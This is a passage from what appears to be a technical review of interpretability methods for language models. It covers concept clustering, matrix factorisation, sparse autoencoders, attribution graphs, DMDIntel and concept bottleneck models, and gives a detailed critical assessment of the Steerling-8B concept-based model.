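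Four annotators also judged LACOAT's explanations of 50 predictions. The cluster helped them understand the prediction in 44 cases, and ChatGPT's summary of the cluster helped in 17. When the model's prediction was wrong, the summary helped in only 1 of 22 cases. It usually failed because it reported no relationship between the text and the cluster. These ratings measure how useful the explanations were to the annotators, not how faithful they were to the model.

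### Matrix factors

Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *COCKATIEL*, come closer to the two-step calculation. Their method, also called COCKATIEL, explains text classifiers:

1. Collect texts or sentences that the model assigns to one class, and record the values in a layer just before the output. The layer must not contain negative values, so the researchers inserted a function that sets them to zero.
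2. Apply non-negative matrix factorisation to these values, as others do to word counts. This yields theme directions and the activation of each theme in each text.
3. Multiply the activations by random masks, run the rest of the model, and measure how much each theme contributes to the variation in the output.
4. Blank each word of a text in turn and record how far each theme's activation falls.

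The measure in step 3 is the total Sobol index. For theme *k*, it is the average variance that remains when every mask except *k*'s is fixed, divided by the total variance. In the "dark comedy" example, menace contributes −2.0 to the logit and humour contributes +2.4. If their masks vary independently and to the same degree, the total variance is proportional to 2.0² + 2.4² = 9.76, so the index is 4.00/9.76 = 0.41 for menace and 0.59 for humour. The index includes interactions between themes and doesn't require a linear readout, but it is never negative, so it doesn't show that menace counts against the film.

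COCKATIEL's display gives each word the colour of the theme that word affects most, without multiplying the two sets of scores together. "Dark" would appear in the colour of humour, because it affects humour (2.0) more than menace (1.6), and the display wouldn't show its effect on menace.

In one test, researchers took a classifier trained to predict overall beer ratings and checked whether its themes matched passages that people had marked as being about appearance, aroma, palate or taste. With 20 themes, the average F1 score was 47.0, compared with 40.9 for the best earlier method. But they picked the best-matching theme for each aspect using the same marked reviews they then reported scores on, which favours methods with many themes to choose from. They acknowledge that the test ignores how much a theme matters to the model, so it measures plausibility.

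COCKATIEL tested faithfulness by removing themes from film reviews in order of importance and tracking the logits. The logits changed faster than with a random order, and much faster than with the reverse order. This supports the ranking of the themes, although COCKATIEL also measures their importance by masking them. The test doesn't cover the scores that link words to themes.

The themes are also very close to the output. Jourdan and colleagues named three of them "the worst movie", "middling movie" and "boring/stupid movie", which are little more than variations on the label "negative". Themes from an earlier layer might show more about how the model arrived at that label, but their effect on the output would be harder to calculate.

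Jourdan's doctoral thesis, *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues* (2024), uses such themes to reduce bias. The method, TaCo, finds the themes that contribute most to predicting a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and removes them from the embeddings. The themes need only carry information about the attribute, whether or not the original classifier used it.

Another kind of factorisation works on the weights alone. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applies singular value decomposition to the output matrix. It expresses the logit of token *t* as

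logit of *t* = Σᵢ *s*ᵢ × *u*ₜᵢ × (*v*ᵢ · *h*),

where *v*ᵢ is a direction in the hidden state, *u*ₜᵢ is its effect on token *t*, and *s*ᵢ is its overall strength. If one keeps every direction, the sum is exact and there is no residual. To interpret a direction, Miyashita lists the tokens with the largest *u*ₜᵢ. The strongest direction in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, favours English spellings with the long *s* of early printed books. One in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B favours "Instances", "Arguments", "Dependencies" and "Errors".

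The sum is exact, but that isn't evidence that the model computes with these directions. Singular value decomposition makes the directions perpendicular to one another, which a model's themes need not be. The sign of each direction is also arbitrary, since reversing both *u* and *v* leaves the sum unchanged, so a list of top tokens describes only one end of the direction. The method also uses no text, so linking a theme to input words requires computing *v*ᵢ · *h* for a real prompt and attributing that number to the prompt's words.

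### Sparse autoencoders

Matrix factorisation usually finds far fewer themes than a hidden state has dimensions. Many researchers suspect that language models have far more themes than dimensions, which is called the superposition hypothesis. The model could store thousands of themes as overlapping directions if only a few were active at once. This would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

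A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for such directions. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set it out, an encoder turns the hidden state *h* into a long list of activations,

*z* = *f*(*W*ₑ*h* + *c*),

where *W*ₑ and *c* are learned and *f* sets most of the results to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the hidden state as *ĥ* = Σ *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ plus a constant. Training minimises

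(distance between *h* and *ĥ*)² + λ × Σ |*z*ⱼ|,

and λ sets how strongly it favours few and small activations. Some versions instead fix the number of active themes directly. The literature calls the learned themes features. For Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on hidden states of 2,304 dimensions, with about 160 features active at a time in their main comparison.

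The directions *d*ⱼ and activations *z*ⱼ can be used directly in the two-step calculation, with the difference between *h* and *ĥ* as the residual. Those autoencoders explained about 85% of the variance in the hidden states. The remaining 15% could matter more or less than its size suggests, depending on how closely it aligns with *w*.

### Attribution graphs

Features in one layer also feed features in later ones. An attribution graph has a point for each input token, each active feature and the output logit, with an arrow for each direct effect. Because the feed-forward blocks are nonlinear, researchers replace each one with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce the block's output from its input through a few active features. If they also fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values for the text, the input to each feature is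 a sum of the effects of earlier points.

When an effect doesn't pass through attention, the arrow from feature *j* to feature *k* has the weight

*z*ⱼ × (*d*ⱼ · *e*ₖ),

where *e*ₖ is the direction to which feature *k* responds. Suppose "dark" gives an early feature for gloomy words an activation of 2.0, and the dot product of that feature's direction with *e*ₖ for menace is 0.8. The arrow then carries 2.0 × 0.8 = 1.6, the amount that "dark" added to menace in the example. To find a word's total effect on the logit, one adds up all the paths between them, as CAGE does for generated text. Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce enters the graph as separate error points.

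The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) mentions two projects of this kind. In circuit tracing (Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), people analyse the graphs and label their parts by hand. Sparse feature circuits (Samuel Marks and colleagues, 2025) automate the search for groups of features that act together, such as those involved in gender bias. Feldhus and Kopf consider describing whole circuits automatically an open problem.

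Because the attention weights stay fixed, such a graph can show that information from "dark" reached the last position but not why the model attended to "dark". The graph also describes a version of the model with some parts replaced, so each arrow is a prediction about the original model. One can test that prediction by changing the feature's activation in the original model and measuring the effect.

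### DMDIntel's scores and the missing output

*DMDIntel* takes another route from internal themes to word scores. It treats the hidden states of successive tokens as the states of a moving system and borrows dynamic mode decomposition, a technique from fluid mechanics. The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt without the text, and subtract the resulting vector from the feed-forward output at every token. This is meant to remove the influence of the instruction.
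2. Find the matrix *A* that best predicts each vector from the one before it, *h*ₜ₊₁ ≈ *Ah*ₜ. One version of the method uses several preceding vectors.
3. Calculate the eigenvectors of *A*, called modes. These are the patterns that *A* only stretches, shrinks or rotates from one token to the next.
4. Keep the five strongest modes.
5. Score each token by how far the vector moves along these modes when the model reads it.

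The last step uses the formula

*s*ₜ = Σᵢ |(*h*ₜ − *h*ₜ₋₁) · *m*ᵢ| / |*m*ᵢ|,

where *m*ᵢ is a mode and |*m*ᵢ| is its length. Nothing in this formula refers to the label or its logit. If someone replaced the output matrix with random numbers, the predictions would change and the scores would stay exactly the same. They measure how strongly a token is present in the hidden states.

The absolute values also hide opposing effects. If the modes were menace and humour, and the words moved the vector by the amounts in the example, "dark" would score 1.6 + 2.0 = 3.6 and "comedy" would score 1.0. Because the formula measures change, a token can also score highly for following a striking one. If the vector's position along a mode is 0 at "a", 5 at "terrible" and 0 again at "and", then "terrible" and "and" both score 5.

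The main test compared each method's top words with a ranking by GPT-4.1, which had read the text and the label. On a sample of 100 texts from each dataset, human annotators agreed with GPT-4.1 about as well as they agreed with one another, except on hate speech, where they agreed with it somewhat less. But GPT-4.1 had no access to the three fine-tuned models, so the comparison measures plausibility. Principal component analysis, which also ignores the output, usually beat integrated gradients and SHAP on this test too. DMDIntel and principal component analysis tended to return longer lists than the other two methods, which makes it easier to cover GPT-4.1's list.

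A separate test replaced the top words with blanks and measured the fall in accuracy. The table gives the results of both tests on hateful posts for Llama, Qwen and Mistral, in that order.

| Method | Share of GPT-4.1's words found | Fall in accuracy after masking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.60 / 0.60 / 0.62 | 50.7 / 57.0 / 34.8 |
| Principal components | 0.60 / 0.60 / 0.67 | 56.9 / 47.8 / 51.2 |
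| DMDIntel | 0.64 / 0.64 / 0.65 | 45.5 / 44.3 / 44.5 |

For Llama and Qwen, DMDIntel found the most reference words, but masking the words it chose had the least effect. It did better on positive reviews, where it came first or a close second for all three models. The masking test also covered negative reviews and recorded falls in confidence, making 18 comparisons in all. DMDIntel came last of the three methods in 8 of them, although the paper describes it as consistently first or second. The test had no comparison with random words, so we can't tell how much of each fall came from damage to the text.

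### Would another run find the same themes?

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, a 2025 paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, states a common objection to internal themes in its title. An autoencoder starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different sets of features.

The "dark comedy" example shows why the data may not settle the matter. Suppose that menace and humour are perpendicular directions of length 1, so the hidden state is 2.0 × menace + 3.0 × humour plus the residual. Now add a third direction, black humour, made up of 0.8 × menace and 1.0 × humour. The same hidden state equals

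2.0 × black humour + 0.4 × menace + 1.0 × humour,

again plus the residual. The weight of black humour on the logit is 0.8 × (−1.0) + 1.0 × 0.8 = 0. On this account, "dark" activates a single theme that has no bearing on the verdict, and there are no opposing effects to discover. The logit and each word's total are the same as before.

Preferring sparsity doesn't determine which account to choose either. An autoencoder that penalises the sum of the activations would favour the second account, whose sum is about 4.0 once black humour is scaled to length 1, compared with 5.0 for the first. But one that limits the number of active themes would favour the first account, which uses two themes rather than three.

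Experiments on the model may not settle which account is right. On the first account, subtracting menace removes 2.0 of it and raises the logit from 0.5 to 2.5. On the second, it removes only 0.4 and raises the logit to 0.9. Both predictions are correct because they describe different changes to the hidden state. A statement such as "dark lowered the logit by 1.6 through menace" therefore depends on the set of themes used, and anyone who reports it should say which set. Retraining with other random seeds can still test a finding, since a path that appears in every run is better evidence about the model than one that appears once.

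### Trained themes and random ones

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find the right themes when the answer is known. They created 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them at a time to make artificial hidden states. Then they trained four types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 features. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as some themes do in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them frequent. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every input, recovered 43%.

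When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 directions, while BatchTopK, another type of autoencoder, recovered only 3. So the directions could be recovered, but a good reconstruction didn't show that an autoencoder had found them. The artificial data may be harder than real hidden states in one respect, because its active directions are more crowded, with 20 in 100 dimensions compared with 160 in 2,304.

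Nobody has a list of the right themes for real hidden states, so the researchers compared trained autoencoders with versions that had random parts. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training. A soft-frozen decoder can adjust each direction as long as its cosine with the starting direction stays at or above 0.8. A frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine what each feature responds to. The table gives results for BatchTopK in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

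| Version | Variance explained | Detecting a property with one feature | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The second test picks the feature that best separates texts with a property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it. A score of 0.50 is chance. The third test changes feature activations so that the model, for example, places Paris in Japan but still treats French as the language spoken in Paris.

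The abstract's claim that random baselines match fully trained autoencoders is based on the best baseline for each test. The frozen decoder came close to full training on detection but did badly on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across models and layers, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three training runs per version.

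The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction whose cosine with its starting point is 0.8 can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real theme perpendicular to that starting point. The encoder is also free to learn. However, the editing score was still 0.68 when the researchers raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which limits the cosine with any perpendicular theme to about 0.31. High scores on these tests are thus weak evidence that the model uses a feature's direction. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of the tests rather than of autoencoders, and they didn't examine the transcoders that attribution graphs depend on.

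### Do the labels fit the themes?

A theme inside the model is a vector, and someone has to name it. Usually, a language model reads the passages that activate a feature most and writes a short description. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this approach in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. To check a description, they had GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from the description alone and compared the predictions with the real activations. According to Feldhus and Kopf, only 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

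Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are hard to explain, and features from sparse autoencoders do better on easier tests. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a description of a feature and asked which of 100 passages activated it. It was right 90% of the time for fully trained autoencoders and 88% of the time for those with a soft-frozen decoder. But the 50 passages that didn't activate the feature were chosen at random, so a vague description can pass. If a feature responded only to murders in comedies, the label "violence" would separate its passages from random ones quite well, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the feature responds to violence in general. Feldhus and Kopf describe contrastive tests that include near misses, such as murders in thrillers, which would expose the error.

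A description of what activates a theme also doesn't tell us how the theme affects the output, and a two-step attribution depends on both. A feature that responds to "murder" might make "mystery" more likely as the next word but have no effect on whether a review counts as negative. To test whether a label correctly describes a feature's effect, researchers raise or lower the feature's activation and check whether the output changes as the label implies.

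The labelling model can also invent a connection. When Yu and colleagues gave ChatGPT the classifier's predicted label, it produced an explanation that connected the text, the cluster and the label, whether or not the label was correct. Miyashita found a direction whose top tokens included "auditor", "Avatar", "vamp" and "sabot", and suggested that it encodes authority, legitimacy and their subversion. A reader can check such a label by measuring the direction's activation on new texts that fit the label and on others that nearly fit it.

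## Can a model be built so that its themes add up to its output?

Themes extracted after training can differ from one run to the next, and their labels may not fit. The alternative is to choose the themes first and train the model to predict through them. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced networks of this kind, called concept bottleneck models, in 2020. They have two stages:

input → concept activations → output.

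The first stage estimates how strongly each concept is present, and the second predicts the output from those estimates alone. For film reviews, the concepts might be humour and menace, and the second stage might score "positive" as 0.8 × humour − 1.0 × menace. Each training example must be labelled with the correct concepts as well as the correct output. Training minimises two losses, one measuring error in the concepts and the other error in the output.

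Humour and menace then account for the whole score, because nothing else reaches the second stage. But the model can't use anything missing from the list, such as the quality of the acting. This is a serious limit for next-word prediction, which depends on grammar, facts and spelling as well as themes. In 2024, Aya Ismail and colleagues extended the design to generative models by adding unknown concepts, which the network learns by itself without labels.

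### Splitting one logit

Steerling-8B applies this idea to a language model with about 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs claims in its release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that the model can trace any token it generates to the input, to concepts people understand, and to training data. A technical report by Madsen and colleagues, who work at Guide Labs, followed in June. Unless another source is named, the figures below are the developer's own measurements.

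The model is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens in any order. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts out fully masked, and the model first fills the position it is most confident about.

Between the last layer and the output matrix, a concept module splits the hidden state *h* into three parts:

*h* = *k̂* + *û* + ε, where *k̂* = Σ *k*ᵢ*K*ᵢ and *û* = Σ *u*ⱼ*U*ⱼ.

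*K*ᵢ is the learned embedding of known concept *i*, and *k*ᵢ is its activation, a number between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from *h*. *U*ⱼ and *u*ⱼ are the same for the unknown concepts. The residual ε is whatever remains, *h* − *k̂* − *û*. If *w* is the output matrix's entry for a token, then

logit = *k̂* · *w* + *û* · *w* + ε · *w*.

The model has 33,732 known and 101,196 unknown concepts. After a later stage of training, it uses only the 32 strongest known and 128 strongest unknown concepts at each position, so a logit has at most 160 concept terms.

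Suppose that *h* is (2, 2) and *w* is (1, 2), so the logit is 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 6.

| Part | Activation × embedding | Contribution | Contribution if humour's activation were 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour (known) | 0.9 × (2, 1) | +3.6 | +1.6 |
| Menace (known) | 0.5 × (0, −1) | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Unknown concept | 0.7 × (0, 2) | +2.8 | +2.8 |
| Residual | (0.2, 0.2) | +0.6 | +2.6 |
| Logit | | 6.0 | 6.0 |

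The last column shows why an exact sum proves little. If the small network had given humour an activation of 0.4, the residual would have made up the difference and the logit would still be 6.0. A diagram in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) shows the same procedure, which removes the concept information to get the residual and then adds that information back. One could split any model's hidden state this way, using arbitrary directions, and the parts would always add up.

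The split gives the exact effect of removing one part while holding the others fixed. Setting humour to 0, for example, lowers the logit by 3.6. For the split to reveal more about the model, training has to make the output matrix depend on the concepts. Madsen and colleagues encourage this by randomly dropping 10% of the residual during training, and 30% in the later stage.

They rank concepts by their contributions to the raw logit, but the difference between two logits can be split among the concepts just as exactly, and it better explains the choice between two tokens.

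### The concept labels

Nobody had a list of concepts that covered a whole training corpus, so Madsen and colleagues built one, called Atlas:

1. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, tag each passage. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. They grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters by the similarity of their embeddings, and discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters.
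3. The same language model named the remaining clusters. The researchers merged near-duplicates and added about 130 labels for tone, demographic references and alignment, for a total of 33,732.
4. They trained a smaller model to assign these labels and ran it on about 11 billion passages of training text.

The labels are noisy. A judging model rated how well they fitted 597,000 new passages, and the average rating was 2.94 on a scale where 2 means weakly present and 3 moderately present.

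A human study tested whether the names make sense. For 100 concepts, researchers listed the words that were unusually frequent in passages with that label and asked nine people to name what the words had in common. People found a recognisable concept in 55% of the responses and called the list incoherent or noisy in 17%. Eight people then rated candidate names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written them. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other participants averaged 3.50, and the names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 and 2.08.

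This is good evidence that the language model names groups of words well, at least for a small sample. But the study used only the labelled texts, so it can't show that the activation called "humour" responds to humour. Its result would have been the same if Steerling-8B had never been trained.

### The training losses

Training minimises the sum of four losses with equal weights:

- The language modelling loss is −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, averaged over the masked positions.
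- The concept loss compares the known activations with the labels. Since a label applies to a whole passage, training first combines the activations at the masked tokens into 1 − Π(1 − *k*ₜ), the probability that the concept occurs at least once. Activations of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 give 0.8. The loss is then −log 0.8 if the passage has the label and −log 0.2 if it doesn't.
- The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between *û* and the part of *h* that the correct known concepts leave over. It trains the unknown concepts to cover what the known ones miss.
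- The independence loss grows with the squared covariances between *k̂* and *û*. It discourages the unknown concepts from repeating what the known ones already express, though it detects only linear overlap.

None of these losses requires a concept's embedding to raise words that fit its name, so Madsen and colleagues checked this separately. They listed the tokens that each embedding raises most and asked Mistral-Small to rate how well they matched the name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means a partial match and 4 means a match with minor noise. Mistral-Small also wrote the names, so its ratings may be too high.

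### Concept leakage

A concept's activation can carry information that its label omits, a problem called concept leakage. Suppose the activation of "sport" is 0.9 for articles about men's teams and 0.8 for articles about women's teams. Both values count as "sport is present", but the output matrix can turn the difference between them into a difference in whether the model predicts "he" or "she". The split would correctly show how much "sport" added to the logit of "he", but a reader would wrongly conclude that the topic alone was responsible.

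The main safeguard in Steerling-8B is to replace the predicted activations with the correct labels during training, at every step at first and in about half the steps later. The labels are either 0 or 1, so they can't carry extra information. This safeguard helps keep concepts close to their names. In an experiment with a smaller model, phasing the labels out completely didn't change the model's capability, but the match between embeddings and names reached only about 2.6, compared with 3.7 when the labels remained in half the steps.

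The later stage of Steerling-8B's training phased the labels out, because they aren't available for users' texts. The match score barely changed, from 3.73 to 3.77. But this score doesn't test for leakage, since a "sport" concept that also carried information about gender could still favour "match" and "coach". The independence loss compares known concepts with unknown ones, never a concept with its own label. A direct test would change only the gender of the team in a text and check whether the activation of "sport" changed.

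### How much the concepts explain

To measure how much of the output comes from concepts, Madsen and colleagues calculate

(|*k̂* · *w*| + |*û* · *w*|) / (|*k̂* · *w*| + |*û* · *w*| + |ε · *w*|).

In the example, the known concepts contribute 2.6 in total, so the result is (2.6 + 2.8)/6.0 = 0.90. The average for Steerling-8B was 0.876, and 0.893 after further training to follow instructions, so the residual's share was about 12% before that training and 11% after it.

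This measure combines known and unknown concepts, and the paper gives no separate figures for them. A model whose known concepts supplied 5% and whose unknown concepts supplied 83% would get almost the same result as Steerling-8B, although its human-readable part would explain hardly anything. Because the measure uses absolute values, it can also understate the residual's importance. If the known concepts contribute +5.0, the unknown ones −4.5 and the residual +0.5, the measure is 0.95, but the residual supplies half of the final logit of 1.0.

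Without the residual, the concepts would account for 100% of the output by definition. The researchers kept it because, in an experiment with a smaller model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation, was about 0.31 without the residual and 0.36 with it.

### The cost in capability

On seven standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%. Six other open models of similar size, released between 2023 and early 2025, averaged 57.8%. Llama 2 and DeepSeek 7B did worse than Steerling-8B, while OLMo 2 was almost 16 points ahead. All six used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training, so Steerling-8B did well for the amount it used. But the models also differ in training data and design, so this comparison can't show how much the concepts lower Steerling-8B's scores.

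The scaling experiments are more informative because Madsen and colleagues trained small models both with and without the concept module. They fitted the lowest loss reached with a given amount of computation *C* to a power law, *C*^α:

| Type of model | α without concepts | α with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token prediction | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

With ten times the computation, the loss of the ordinary models falls by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them. The researchers describe the increase in loss from the module as a small, fixed offset, but if the exponents differ, the gap changes with scale. Here it shifts in the module's favour, partly as an artefact of using the same number of concepts for every model. The module takes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B's, which the researchers acknowledge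 holds back the smallest models and steepens the curve.

The results therefore provide no evidence that concepts reduce performance more as models grow, at least for small models. Training Steerling-8B took about 250 times as much computation as the largest of these experiments. Its loss was 2.72, somewhat worse than the 2.61 predicted from the small models. The report doesn't compare it with a model of the same size trained on the same data without concepts, so the effect of concepts on performance at 8 billion parameters remains unknown.

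The four interpretability measures also improved with more computation. Steerling-8B came close to the predictions for the concepts' share of the output (0.876, predicted 0.915) and for how well the concepts matched their names (3.77, predicted 3.87). Its independence loss was lower than predicted (1.55, predicted 2.16). Training the model to follow instructions then raised this loss to 2.86, so the known and unknown concepts overlap more in the version people would chat with.

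The fourth measure, the concept loss, matched its predicted value of 0.002, but this is weak evidence that the model detects the right concepts. Passages in the labelling test had about eight of the 33,732 possible labels each. If that is typical, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0023.

### A learned meaning for "absent"

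Steerling-8B's word scores come from integrated gradients, with the mask token's embedding as the baseline. During training, tokens were masked with widely varying probability, so the model learned what to predict when a word is missing. This gives it a baseline that ordinary next-token models lack.

Developers can also add this ability to an existing model. Madsen and colleagues credit a 2024 paper by Andreas Madsen and others with doing this by fine-tuning on masked inputs, which means hiding random words in the training texts but keeping the correct answers. The model learns to answer as well as it can from the remaining words, so tests that remove words give it inputs similar to those it trained on. Unlike in F-Fidelity, the fine-tuned model is also the one people use.

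Steerling-8B is trained this way from the start. During instruction tuning, it learns with words masked in the user's prompt as well as the answer, whereas LLaDA, the diffusion model whose recipe it adapts, has only the answer masked at this stage. This matters because people usually want to explain the prompt.

However, too much masking is harmful. During the main training run, the typical share of masked tokens rose from 20% to 80%, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The score recovered after the researchers returned to an even spread of masking rates.

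Familiar inputs avoid the problems that strange text causes. But Shapley values can still credit "dreadful" for helping the model infer a masked rating, as they do with natural replacements.

### The path from the mask to the word

Madsen and colleagues claim that the path from the mask token's embedding to a word's embedding stays within the range of inputs the model was trained on, but only its two ends do. The points between them belong to no token, as with any other baseline. The model was trained on texts with half their tokens masked, but each token was either fully present or fully masked.

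The researchers reply that the model was trained on many inputs with words replaced by masks, so the path from mask to word has a well-defined direction. That supports using the mask as the baseline, but not relying on the gradients between mask and word. If all the words move along their paths together, the scores still add up to the difference in output between two inputs like those in training, but how that difference is divided among the words depends on intermediate inputs unlike those in training.

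The paper's formula describes the path of a single word but doesn't specify whether the other words move too. If they stay fixed, the exact integral is the logit with the word minus the logit with the word masked. One extra run of the model gives this difference, using only familiar inputs. The paper itself defines a word's effect as this difference. None of its four interpretability measures tests the word scores.

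### What happens before the last step

The exact split applies only from the final hidden state onward, after 32 layers of ordinary computation. It can show that humour added 3.6 to the logit, but not which words activated humour. Steerling-8B reports word scores and concept scores as two separate lists. Connecting words to concepts requires the same two-step calculation used for themes found after training, with all the difficulties of attribution in a deep network.

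Early attempts to steer the model suggest that concepts can play different roles in the last step and in earlier layers. The researchers added a concept's embedding to the hidden states of earlier layers, which should have made the concept more active. This often failed with less common concepts, and roughly a third never became active, however strong the steering. The researchers attribute this to the lack of such additions in the model's training, and later training on them improved the results. But the split was already exact when the steering failed, so it had not shown how the earlier layers represent those concepts.

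The writer of a forum post about the *Steerling-8B* release objected that training on concept labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. This objection holds for the earlier layers but not for the last step, where changing an activation while holding the other parts fixed does change the logit. Madsen and colleagues claim only to answer specific questions about the model's inputs, concepts and training data, not to make the whole model understandable.

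Steerling-8B has had little outside testing. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) ran the model and replaced the predicted activations of known concepts with chosen values. According to the paper's full title, mechanistic methods can't correct language models' errors "despite near-perfect internal representations". This result is about controlling a model rather than explaining its output. The paper also describes the 33,732 concepts as medical, although medicine makes up only 8% of the Atlas library. Guide Labs has released the model, so other groups could test its word and concept scores, but none seem to have published such a test yet.
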